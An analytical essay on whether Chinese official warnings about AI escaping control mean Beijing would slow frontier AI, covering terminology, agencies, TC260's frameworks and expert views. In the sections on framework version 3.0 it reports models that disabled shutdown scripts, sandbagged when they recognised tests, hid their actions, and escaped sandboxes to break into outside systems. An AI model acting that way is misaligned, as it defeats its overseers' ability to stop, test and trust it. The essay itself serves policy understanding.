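# Do Beijing's warnings about losing control of AI predict whether China will slow frontier AI development?

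## What slowing would mean and who decides in Beijing

In mid-September 2026 the Chinese government both warned that artificial intelligence could escape human control and rejected American calls to slow AI development. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to the calls by complaining of fear-mongering (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). A day later, Guo stressed the need to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026).

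On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asked the AI industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. They were talking about frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Chinese companies now build models close to that frontier. American companies could lose their lead if they slowed down and Chinese companies did not, so much of the argument over slowing is about what Beijing would do.

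People trying to predict whether China will slow frontier AI development have three main sources: statements by Chinese leaders and regulators, China's record of enforcing its existing AI rules, and the campaign against Chinese internet, finance, tutoring and gaming companies from roughly late 2020 to 2022 (the "2021 crackdown"). Using any of them requires knowing which kind of slowing is meant, what the Chinese words mean, and how much authority a given text carries.

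### What "slowing" can mean

Slowing, as a government policy, means any deliberate act that delays the training or release of more capable models. People use the word in public debate for at least five different measures, some of which would not affect frontier capability.

A halt or cap on large training runs would slow development most. A training run is the computation, often months long, in which a model acquires its abilities, and a government could forbid runs above a certain size or limit how fast companies scale them up. The American proposals of 2026 stop short of a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" but giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators placed inside each company to check. Companies in democracies would coordinate next, followed by coordination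 with authoritarian governments where possible. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, and asked for legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors. So the proposal that Beijing dismissed in September was for a managed rate of progress, not a moratorium.

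Tests before release work differently because an official body examines a finished model and can hold it back. This delays public access and takes the developer time and money, but it doesn't restrict training. A company can keep using an unreleased model in-house, including to help build the next one. One of Amodei's two stated worries is AI's growing part in building AI, so testing before release would leave out much of what the American proposals are meant to address. Some specialists expect China to take this approach. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on a speech Xi Jinping gave in July 2026, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese providers can put out.

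Limits on releasing weights would restrict a practice that is important to Chinese companies. A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Zhou Li (周, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, counts three leading Chinese models of 2026 as open-weight: Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 ranked fourth among the 189 models that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared. The safety argument for keeping such weights private is that users can remove or weaken an open model's protections, and the developer cannot repair every copy. Against this, Schaefer argues that China has a strategic interest in open release because free Chinese models make the rest of the world dependent on Chinese technology, and notes that Xi reaffirmed the commitment to open source in July. A ban on publishing weights would delay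 one form of release without weakening the developer's own best model, though rivals who learn from published weights might advance more slowly.

A government could limit foreign access to its AI models while telling its companies to train faster, so such limits reveal very little about the pace of development. In July 2026 Chinese authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting overseas use of the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. In the DigiChina collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies found it unclear whether the proposed restrictions came from worry about the models' behaviour or about leaking know-how.

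The last sense of slowing is slower adoption of AI across the economy, but Chinese policy strongly promotes adoption. The State Council, China's cabinet, has an "AI+" plan to spread the technology through industry and daily life. It aims for adoption of new intelligent devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Slower adoption would reduce the revenue that pays for training, but frontier development could otherwise continue at the same pace. China could also, in principle, cap training while still promoting adoption.

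### Loss of control and the Chinese vocabulary

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, in which the system follows the instructions of someone who means harm. A small-scale version already appears in testing. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), cites reports of models that were told to shut down but altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working.

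The Chinese word for losing control, *shikong* (失控), is an everyday one. TC260 uses it both for AI agents that their operators can no longer control and for a single robot that goes wrong in a warehouse fleet. An official who warns of *shikong* may therefore mean a machine that humanity cannot switch off, or an industrial accident. Arcesati reads Xi's use of the term in July as a reference to AI systems going wrong, but doubts that it shows concern about alignment (whether a model's goals match what people intend) as safety researchers abroad understand it.

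*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", often isn't used to mean the opposite of *shikong*, "loss of control", though the two words look like opposites. Arcesati says it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, so a call for "controllable AI" may be a call to buy Chinese chips.

*Anquan* (安全) causes the most trouble because it means both "safety" and "security". The cover of TC260's framework translates it as "safety" in the document's English title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's English name. The word is also in the Chinese name of the Ministry of State Security. The double meaning also affects which risks TC260 includes. Its list of "inherent safety risks of AI" has both models that deceive their evaluators and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips and software. An American safety researcher would see export controls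 as a trade issue, but they fit under *anquan*, as does a model that produces politically forbidden text.

Either "AI safety" or "AI security" can mislead readers of official translations. The first may make them think of research on rogue superintelligence and see Beijing as an ally, while the second may make them think of censors and hackers and dismiss the text as irrelevant. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. Even "human control" is ambiguous, and Lee asks whose control it means. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) says Beijing might respond to a rogue system by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and detaining the people responsible. In that account, the state's control over people and networks is the safeguard against losing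 control of AI.

The September refusal also poses a translation problem. Xinhua's Chinese report, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (吴 and 曹, 2026), gives Guo's original phrase, which means roughly "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". It also gives the question he was asked, which included Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Xinhua's English report left that claim out. Guo may have been dismissing talk of a Chinese threat at least as much as talk of dangerous AI, a possibility that the translation "fear-mongering" obscures.

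### Who makes AI policy

The Party centre, meaning Xi and the small leadership around him, wants both rapid development and political stability. It can compel everyone else, but it has not usually written the rules. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) followed the clauses of China's first two binding AI regulations back to their origins. Xi set the direction and served as the final backstop for decisions, while mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies supplied most of the content. Companies even persuaded regulators to replace the word "deepfakes" with the blander "deep synthesis". That history ends in 2022, however, and the leadership has since paid closer attention to the subject. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group writes in the DigiChina collection that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks on AI, and that Xi gave it a prominent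 place in July.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a Party organ, is the main regulator of online content and generative AI. It drafted both regulations that Sheehan studied. Its main concern is what people see and say online, and it can require companies to register algorithms, carry out security assessments and label synthetic media. Lee argues that Chinese developers worry more about a content violation that could jeopardise their business than about any future capability threshold.

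The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence service and also polices political threats at home. It wants to stop hostile forces from using AI against the Party and to prevent secrets from leaking through it. The ministry can investigate and detain people, so companies have some reason to heed its warnings. But it signed neither of the two founding AI regulations and does not license models.

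Two economic agencies tend to favour faster AI development. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning body, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) carry out much of the AI+ plan. The NDRC can approve or hold up large investment projects. MIIT licenses telecoms businesses and has co-signed the CAC's rules, so it doesn't simply oppose regulation. Lee sorts the agencies into a "control" side and a "speed" side but concedes that the two overlap in practice. Local officials have their own reasons to build computing centres and show off adoption. Lee also finds little sign in public military doctrine that anyone in the armed forces wants restraint.

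According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the science ministry was the key agency for AI from 2017 to early 2020, a period of heavy investment and very little regulation. It now helps review the ethics of research, and Lee places it near the small community of Chinese researchers who work on frontier risks and have far less institutional power than the security and industrial agencies.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260, which writes standards under the CAC's supervision, China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 worked with research institutes and companies on its 2026 framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The nonbinding framework calls for preventing loss of control but names promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

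These powers suit some ways of slowing AI development much better than others. The CAC could add capability tests to the assessments it already runs. A cap on training would almost certainly take an order from the Party centre. Lu notes that China concentrates on AI applications and imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models, and a cap would also interfere with the work of the NDRC and MIIT.

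### How much authority a text carries

Chinese official texts on AI come from many sources, but foreign readers often quote them as if "Beijing" had written them all. They rank roughly as follows by political authority.

1. **A speech by the top leader.** Officials treat Xi's words as instructions. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), from the website of the Party's theory journal, describes the July speech as fundamental guidance for global AI governance. In September TC260 adopted Xi's phrase about raising risk awareness and ensuring that AI is *anquan* and *kekong* as a guiding principle of its framework.
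2. **A Party decision.** The Central Committee adopts it collectively and it commits the whole bureaucracy, usually in general terms. State Council plans such as AI+ come a little lower and set targets for officials.
3. **A law or binding rule.** The regulation on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, is one example. Regulators can punish a company for breaking it.
4. **A standard.** TC260's framework belongs here. It is guidance, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they judge a company.
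5. **A ministry essay.** Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published one on six AI risks in September 2026. It shows what one powerful ministry thinks and would like others to do. A foreign ministry spokesperson's answer to a reporter fits at about this level, and its audience is largely abroad.
6. **A state media commentary.** Sheehan treats these as signals of what the Party cares about. Some prepare the ground for a policy, and others explain one after the fact.
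7. **A think-tank report.** It binds nobody, yet Sheehan found that debate among scholars and advisers often did the most to shape what the rules finally contained.

The items on this list rank differently by political authority than by legal force. Xi's speech has more political authority than any regulation, but regulators cannot fine a company for ignoring it until someone turns it into a rule.

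It is also hard to tell whether some texts reflect official policy. In November 2026, *Qiushi* published an article warning that AI could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan considers the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, but concedes that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The article does not call for slowing down.

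## What Chinese leaders and regulators have said about losing control of AI

Chinese officials warned foreign diplomats about uncontrollable AI as early as 2023. By 2026, Xi Jinping was using the phrase "loss of control" in public. Regulators who had once described a hypothetical future system were by then citing reports of models that had deceived their testers. No known official statement proposes capping training or slowing development.

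### From the Security Council to the Politburo, 2023–2026

On 18 July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that governments had to stop AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and that people should always be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zhang spoke for the government, but to foreign diplomats, and the quoted remarks contained no instructions to Chinese agencies or companies. At the same briefing Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences went further and said that AI could cause human extinction, but Zeng spoke as a scientist, so the remark isn't evidence of government policy. Both speakers' remarks come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns for an international halt to work on superintelligence.

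The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 carried more authority because Xi had proposed it. The foreign ministry published it, mainly for other governments. It supported UN talks on an international institution to govern AI and called on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xi used nearly the same words in 2026, so the demand for human control predates the recent alarm about losing it. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023, agreeing with the United States and others that many AI risks are best handled through international cooperation.

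The first high-level domestic text was a long decision on reform that the Party's Central Committee adopted on 18 July 2024. One clause calls for a system to oversee AI *anquan* (safety or security). The clause has more authority than anything an ambassador says, but it is very vague. It appears in the same sentence as cybersecurity, in the decision's section on national security, and doesn't mention machines escaping human control.

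Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, spoke to the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee and heads the Party commission on science and technology. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that Ding called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect, and said that China would not compete recklessly. Of the statements by senior leaders, this one comes closest to criticising the AI race itself. But Ding also presented safety as a condition for going fast, comparing AI to driving on a highway, where a driver without working brakes cannot safely accelerate.

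Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranking leader, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and asked for a global governance framework as soon as possible. Zheng Nanning, the expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, gave a more specific warning at the conference, saying that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It isn't public whether Zheng told the Politburo the same thing, but the leaders had at least heard from someone who took the danger seriously.

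Xi raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026. At these sessions, the country's top two dozen or so leaders hear an expert lecture, and outsiders see only a summary. Rebecca Arcesati writes in the DigiChina collection that Xi was discussing future technologies in general, not AI alone. Still, he was speaking to the people who run China, so the remark is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than statements made in New York or Davos.

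### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi gave the keynote at the next World AI Conference, in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. According to Arcesati, the speech included Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xi was formally addressing foreign guests, and announced 5,000 training places for developing countries, but he was also heard by Chinese officials, who treat his words as instructions.

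The warning takes up little of the speech. Xi made four recommendations, on innovation, security, respect for different civilisations and global governance, in that order, and used the word *shikong* (loss of control) once, close to the end. In the official English version, which the Yunnan provincial foreign affairs office published beside the Chinese text, Xi said that with AI advancing at "a staggering speed", countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence links the two ideas more closely, and means roughly that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve these measures. Xi took rapid progress as given and asked for safeguards that keep up with it, though he could easily have used that sentence to recommend a slower pace.

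Scholarship gives little help with what Xi meant by *shikong*. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security-policy centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. The glossary uses the ordinary meaning, which covers both a machine that stops following rules or human wishes and people who can no longer manage the machine.

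Xi's second recommendation, which is more detailed, asks countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) of AI. Arcesati thinks the distinction could mean that Xi worries about flaws in the design of models, and so about unpredictable behaviour. That may be right, but the two terms are also standard categories in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Its inherent risks range from deceptive models to biased training data and insecure chips. Its secondary risks are the effects of AI on society and the environment, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. Xi's phrase therefore covers almost everything that might go wrong with AI apart from misuse, which the speech mentions separately. It shows that Xi was using the regulators' terms, but not which of these risks worried him most.

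Xi then called for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". He had already given Chinese officials the same instruction on monitoring, warning and response at the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, and in July 2026 he repeated it to the world. Such systems help a government notice and contain trouble. They would slow development only if someone with the power to stop a training run acted on a warning, and Xi didn't say who that would be or how much danger would justify stopping.

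In the same passage, Xi said that countries should jointly oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI and should not put their own security above that of others. He named nobody, but Chinese officials regularly describe American export controls on chips in these terms. Alongside his words about human control, Xi was asking for fewer obstacles to China's AI industry.

In his first recommendation, Xi calls AI a "rare, historic opportunity" and encourages open source and sharing. This fits badly with the warning about control, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Two months later TC260 listed the safety weaknesses of open models, but it also criticised closed models for having safety rules that are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. Chinese developers similarly defend open weights by saying that security teams can inspect and adapt them.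 Xi did not try to reconcile openness with control, which a government that put preventing loss of control first would probably have had to do.

Near the end, Xi called AI a "fine steed" that China would make gallop "with both speed and stability". Zhang Jun had earlier compared it to a runaway horse at the Security Council.

### The three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has published a version of its framework every September since 2024, and all three versions describe loss of control in far more detail than any leader's speech does.

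TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, this was the first time China had included an explicit loss-of-control scenario in such a document. TC260 did not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Western work on AI risk describes a similar sequence. TC260 gave no example of a system that had taken any of these steps.

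Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. TC260 added an earlier step to the scenario, a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which the AI gathers resources, replicates and seeks power. If capability grows steadily, regulators can test each model and spot dangers early, but a sudden jump could make previous test results useless. That seems to be a reason for developers to take precautions before or during training.

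Its remedies mostly apply later. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes proposals for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations, and a rule that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. Such a switch works only if the AI cannot interfere with it, and within a year TC260 was citing reports of models that had interfered with such controls.

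Version 2.0 also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Reuters reported that a commentary on the CAC's website explained it as protection against threats to human survival and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose". Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also writing on the CAC's site, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to China Daily. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates. The CAC published such commentaries, which suggests it was comfortable with the stronger reading. But the commentators are experts explaining a nonbinding text, and their words carry less weight than the text itself.

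Version 3.0, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026, changes the evidence by citing industry reports of things that models have already done. Besides the models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, it describes some that recognised a test and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done, to get a better evaluation. Others escaped an isolated test environment to raise their scores and then broke into real systems outside it, according to the document. TC260 doesn't name the models, but the last description fits the OpenAI agents that escaped and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Chinese models have shown related behaviour. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox that Britain's AI Security Institute had built to contain it, The Straits Times reported.

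TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can control and interrupt a model, and on whether safety tests are valid. It also says that AI agents pursuing legitimate tasks may form the intention to attack a computer network and then do so on their own. In the 2024 scenario, AI became dangerous after becoming self-aware, but by 2026 TC260 was describing dangerous behaviour that does not require self-awareness. This is much closer to how safety researchers abroad think about the problem.

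The preface to version 3.0 goes further on the pace of AI development than anything else in the official record. TC260 writes that AI already tends to accelerate its own progress, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology's "speed and direction" will exceed human foresight and control. Dario Amodei relied partly on the same observation in his proposal for slowing down, published two days earlier, but he concluded that companies should control the rate of improvement, while TC260 asked only that people watch it closely.

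Elsewhere the committee describes governance that "runs alongside" the technology (随行伴跑). Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the bodies that drafted version 3.0, told CCTV News that this means updating the framework as the technology changes. Unlike Amodei, who wants AI to advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up, TC260 wants regulators to move faster.

Li also said that under the planned checks, companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review and spot-check them, with tests continuing as the technology changes. These checks would find many ordinary faults, but they are weakest against a model that behaves well only when it knows it is being tested, as TC260's own examples show. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support centre, told the same broadcaster that regular professional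 testing for weak safety guardrails, contaminated training data and hidden backdoors was still missing and urgently needed.

### Audiences at home and abroad

Until 2024, Chinese officials used their most vivid language about control when addressing foreigners. Zhang spoke in New York about stop buttons, while the Central Committee's decision a year later had only one clause on oversight. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that China was telling foreigners what they wanted to hear.

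The frameworks make it harder to believe that the warnings are meant only to impress foreigners. Sheehan and Singer argue that a text for foreigners should be read as diplomacy, whereas a text for Chinese regulators and companies is more likely to reflect real thinking and to forecast future rules. They judge version 2.0 to be mainly domestic. The first version had already led to Chinese technical standards, and TC260 released the second at the CAC's cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later. The framework clearly has some diplomatic use, since TC260 supplied an official English translation of each version and tied the first to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. But version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk for Chinese regulators to apply, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese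 standards. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would hardly need those grades.

Version 3.0 came out on the same day that the foreign ministry dismissed the American calls to slow down, and shortly before talks between Xi and Donald Trump. The timing is only weak evidence that it was a reply to Washington, because TC260 had published in the second or third week of September in both earlier years, and a document of this length takes months to prepare.

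TC260 described loss of control in 2024, almost two years before Xi is known to have used the term about AI. Specialists worked out the danger, and Xi later adopted some of their vocabulary. His wording then influenced theirs. The principle on preventing loss of control in version 3.0 repeats, nearly word for word, Xi's July sentence on monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It opens by naming out-of-control AI agents as a prominent risk, which is more specific than Xi had been.

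Domestic texts also weigh loss of control against other concerns. After version 2.0 appeared, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that highly capable AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Sheehan and Singer found that concern about political content had driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk in both words and practice.

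Some state bodies have nevertheless begun to prepare. On 10 February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added model deception, self-awareness and loss of control to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In May the CAC and other agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk in new guidelines for AI agents. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. His warning was about foreign AI, so it is hardly an argument for China to slow its own.

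### No official proposal for a slower pace

In the statements described here, no leader, diplomat or regulator asks for a limit on the size of training runs, a pause or slower improvement. MIRI's collection is useful evidence of this because MIRI wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence and searched for signs that China would cooperate, so it had good reason to include any such proposal. It found official support for human control, common rules and international institutions, but nothing from the government on limiting training. The collection's only call for a pause is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which Zeng Yi signed as an individual.

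Several official statements do not call for a slowdown, though they may sound as if they do. Zhang's stop button and TC260's circuit breakers would halt a system that is already running, but the developer could still train a stronger one. Ding objected to reckless competition between countries without saying what speed would be safe. In version 2.0, TC260 did propose restricting training by removing sensitive data about weapons, which would change what a model learns without limiting how capable it can become.

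Version 3.0 lists its remedies under headings such as regulatory sandboxes (supervised spaces for trying out new technology), safety management and guidance for developers. TC260 says it will study common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks but does not say what the guidelines might contain. Beijing has not made a proposal like Anthropic's to place independent monitors inside AI companies, although The Straits Times notes that Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments.

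These texts don't forbid a slowdown either. TC260 tells the authorities to act promptly against risks to "human survival and development" but doesn't specify what action to take. Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who discussed the framework on state television, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that safety measures should depend on the level of risk that emerges during innovation. A regulator could use that principle to hold back a dangerous model. But Wen was explaining how to balance safety with innovation, and no official has said publicly how dangerous a model would have to be before the state delayed it.

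## The view that the warnings show China would join a slowdown

Some supporters of a slowdown treat the official warnings as evidence that Beijing would join one. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a MIRI memo that collects many of those warnings, concludes only that China has been willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017 and that its government and leading experts want to coordinate. The memo does not say that China would slow its frontier AI development, either alone or with the United States, so anyone who cites it for that claim needs further argument.

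### Negotiating, slowing together and slowing alone

A government can join talks to influence the rules or learn about a rival without giving anything up, so its willingness to negotiate commits it to very little. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that China accepted no new requirements when it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Chinese officials also had other reasons to attend the summit, including a fear of being shut out of international governance.

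In a joint slowdown, China would go further and accept limits on training, or on how fast its companies build stronger models, if the United States accepted similar ones. MIRI proposes such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which a coalition led by the two countries would limit the scale of training until developers can build superintelligence safely. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues for a conditional treaty, with limits that take effect only when threats such as loss of control get too close. The two governments could then sign without agreeing on when dangerous AI will arrive, though they would still have to agree on the warning signs.

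If China slowed down alone, the American lead would grow. Supporters of a joint slowdown don't need China to slow down alone, and the warnings give them little reason to expect it.

A government can also act on AI risks by itself without slowing down. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel", where each country tests its models and builds safeguards for its own security, whatever the other does. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts the idea and rules out restraint that one side offers only because the other agrees to it. A joint slowdown would depend on such restraint, and Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now.

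Whether a joint slowdown could hold depends on what each leadership fears most. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise to slow unless someone can enforce it. If both leaderships fear losing control more than they value being ahead, they are instead in what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The main obstacle would then be distrust, which inspections can reduce. Those who expect China to join a slowdown are in effect claiming that its leaders have these priorities, or soon will.

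In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Sheehan told the journalist Derek Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real, but doubted that superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage. If a lead is worth less, a country gives up less by slowing down. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in September by the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who make a similar point, saying that even the winner of an AI race could not escape the technology's dangers. They wanted cooperation, which falls short of asking for a slower pace.

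### The argument from the warnings

The first argument for this view is that Chinese scientists and officials have been giving these warnings for years. In 2021 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who has briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper about machines that repeatedly improve themselves, and concluded that the result would be catastrophic without countermeasures. In the same year an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to remain always under human control. Xi repeated the demand in his Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and again in July 2026. Chinese officials kept warning even after DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 made AI a source of national pride and a hope for economic growth. If they had only been feigning concern because China was behind, they would have had a good reason to stop then.

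MIRI's date of 2017 is less convincing because it rests on China's national AI development plan, which discussed governance but mainly set out how China would lead the world in AI by 2030.

The warnings have also started coming from more senior leaders. MIRI's memo, issued in April 2026, originally opened with Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos. The July version included Xi's Shanghai speech, and by October MIRI had moved that speech to the opening and added TC260's passage on self-improving AI. Chinese officials who want stronger safeguards can now quote Xi in support.

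The memo is weak evidence for another claim supporters make, that many of the warnings are in Chinese and meant for Chinese officials. Only one of its thirteen entries, TC260's framework, is a government text written mainly for Chinese readers. The others include speeches at the UN and Davos, an international declaration and a panel with an American senator. One scientist, Zeng Yi, appears in four entries. MIRI was looking for promising signs, so a critic can fairly say that it quoted selectively.

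Chinese experts also give such warnings to each other, and it is hard to see those remarks as a performance for foreigners. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reviews the views of three prominent researchers, mostly through Chinese-language sources. Many of these are speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of the field in China, told a conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary.

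The wider record gives less reason to expect a slowdown, however. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defences, and said that people should build stronger shields instead of dulling the spear. Gao also favours speed. "Development is paramount," he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gao would restrict only systems that can exceed their design parameters or change their own objectives. That exception could support a narrow agreement, since it covers some of the systems that most worry Western researchers. But a ban on one kind of system would leave China free to develop everything else as fast as it liked.

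The last part of the argument is that the Party does not tolerate independent centres of power, and an AI that copied itself and resisted orders would be one. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) adds that the leadership may have more to fear from Chinese models than from foreign ones, because China's internet controls keep many foreign products away from ordinary citizens, while a dangerous home-grown system would already be inside those controls. The Central Committee's 2024 decision fits this account. Sheehan concludes that the Party had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, because the decision's clause on AI oversight comes after items on disasters, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, and a separate section deals with AI-generated content.

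The inference from fearing a loss of control to joining a slowdown is the most intuitive part of the case, but it has the least direct evidence. If China's leaders feared uncontrollable AI, they could monitor data centres more closely or build better off-switches while still training at full speed. They also fear depending on a stronger America. Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old Party phrase, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The fear of losing control would lead to a joint slowdown only if the leaders decided that safeguards could not keep up with the models and that Washington would really slow down too.

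### CnAISDA and the people behind it

Supporters of this view can also point to a growing community of specialists and the organisation that represents it abroad, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. Chinese scientists at a Beijing conference in June 2024 were enthusiastic about creating one, and the Central Committee's decision a month later gave them official language to build on. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then tried to become the national institute, and several websites claimed to represent it. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit, as a network of existing institutions. Singer and colleagues think this design spared the government from having to choose between the rival groups.

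Several of the network's leading figures have unusual access to officials. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, has received a public letter of praise from Xi. He told the World AI Conference in 2024 that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing about the risks. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council, chaired the committee that made the 2021 demand for human control. Zeng Yi sits on a national AI governance committee and runs a safety institute in Beijing. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been the network's main public spokesperson.

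Critics object that scientists don't speak for the state. A contributor to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, argues that people in China have little say over the technological future that others are building in their name. Sheehan replies that Chinese academics often have more influence on policy than their American peers because they fill the government's advisory bodies, while company executives are less able to shape public debate. His best example is the phrase about human control, which appeared in the work of Xue's committee two years before Xi's initiative. The similar wording doesn't prove that the committee was Xi's source, but it does show that a concern raised by specialists can later appear in the leadership's statements. China's leaders have not similarly adopted a scientist's call for a pause.

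CnAISDA has little power, as others point out. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had dedicated staff, research teams or a budget, whereas Britain had given its institute over 100 staff and about £50 million a year. CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government but does not test models itself. Its website was only in English. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official from the NDRC, China's planning agency, has confirmed that CnAISDA has government backing, but Singer and colleagues think the government backs it mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions.

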